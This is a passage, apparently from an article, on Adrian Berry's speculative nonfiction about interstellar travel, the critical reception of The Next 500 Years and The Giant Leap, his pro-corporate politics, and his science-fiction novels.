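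This is far better physics than *The Iron Sun*, but the engineering would be extremely difficult. A thousand-tonne ship moving that fast has as much kinetic energy as the world now uses in almost sixty years, and the crew would have to shed all of it to stop. Berry's engine was the interstellar ramjet, which would scoop up hydrogen on the way and use it as fuel. Later calculations suggested that the scoop would probably slow the ship more than the engine could speed it up.

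In *The Giant Leap* (1999) Berry brought the date forward, predicting that people would colonise planets outside the solar system within 200 years. He opened with the burning of Giordano Bruno in 1600, in what BookPage (2001) called "a compelling account", then covered the printing press, the rising speed of vehicles and attempts to police the internet. The reviewer gave the book a starred review and saw its real subject as the evolution of society and its "inevitable move beyond our home planet". Berry had ended his 1974 book with a similar argument about Bacon. Bruno is an awkward example for this argument, because his belief in other worlds was only part of the case against him. His judges also accused him of denying central Christian doctrines.

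By the 1990s Berry had become more explicit that corporate enterprise would bring this future about. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction says *The Giant Leap* sets its speculations among "politicized arguments about the inevitable primacy of corporate enterprise". It warns that the book can feel like a libertarian tract, but says the scientific explanations are clear enough to be worth reading anyway. A university teacher choosing books for a first-year seminar in 1996 had the same complaint about the earlier book, *The Next 500 Years*. He wrote in Doug's Library that it started fairly readably but that Berry too often inserted "a big, sour dose of politics".

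Among other reviewers, Fred DeJarnette, in *American Scientist*, found *The Next 500 Years* stimulating, and Roland Green, in *Booklist*, thought *The Giant Leap* was the best available guide to its subject.

Events since Berry wrote have given his politics some support. A private company, SpaceX, has done more than any government to make rockets reusable and launches cheaper. But Nasa contracts paid for much of SpaceX's early development, and companies have made their money in space mostly from satellites and government customers. None of this shows that private enterprise would pay for a voyage to another star, from which investors could expect no return in their lifetimes.

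Berry also wrote two novels of political intrigue set in a distant planetary system, *Koyama's Diamond* (1982) and *Labyrinth of Lies* (1984). An *Economist* reviewer found their reporter hero unrealistic, partly because he never worried about his expenses. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Hale, Martin* lists Berry as the possible author of another novel, *The Fourth Reich* (1965), a thriller about Germans who cause chaos in Africa.
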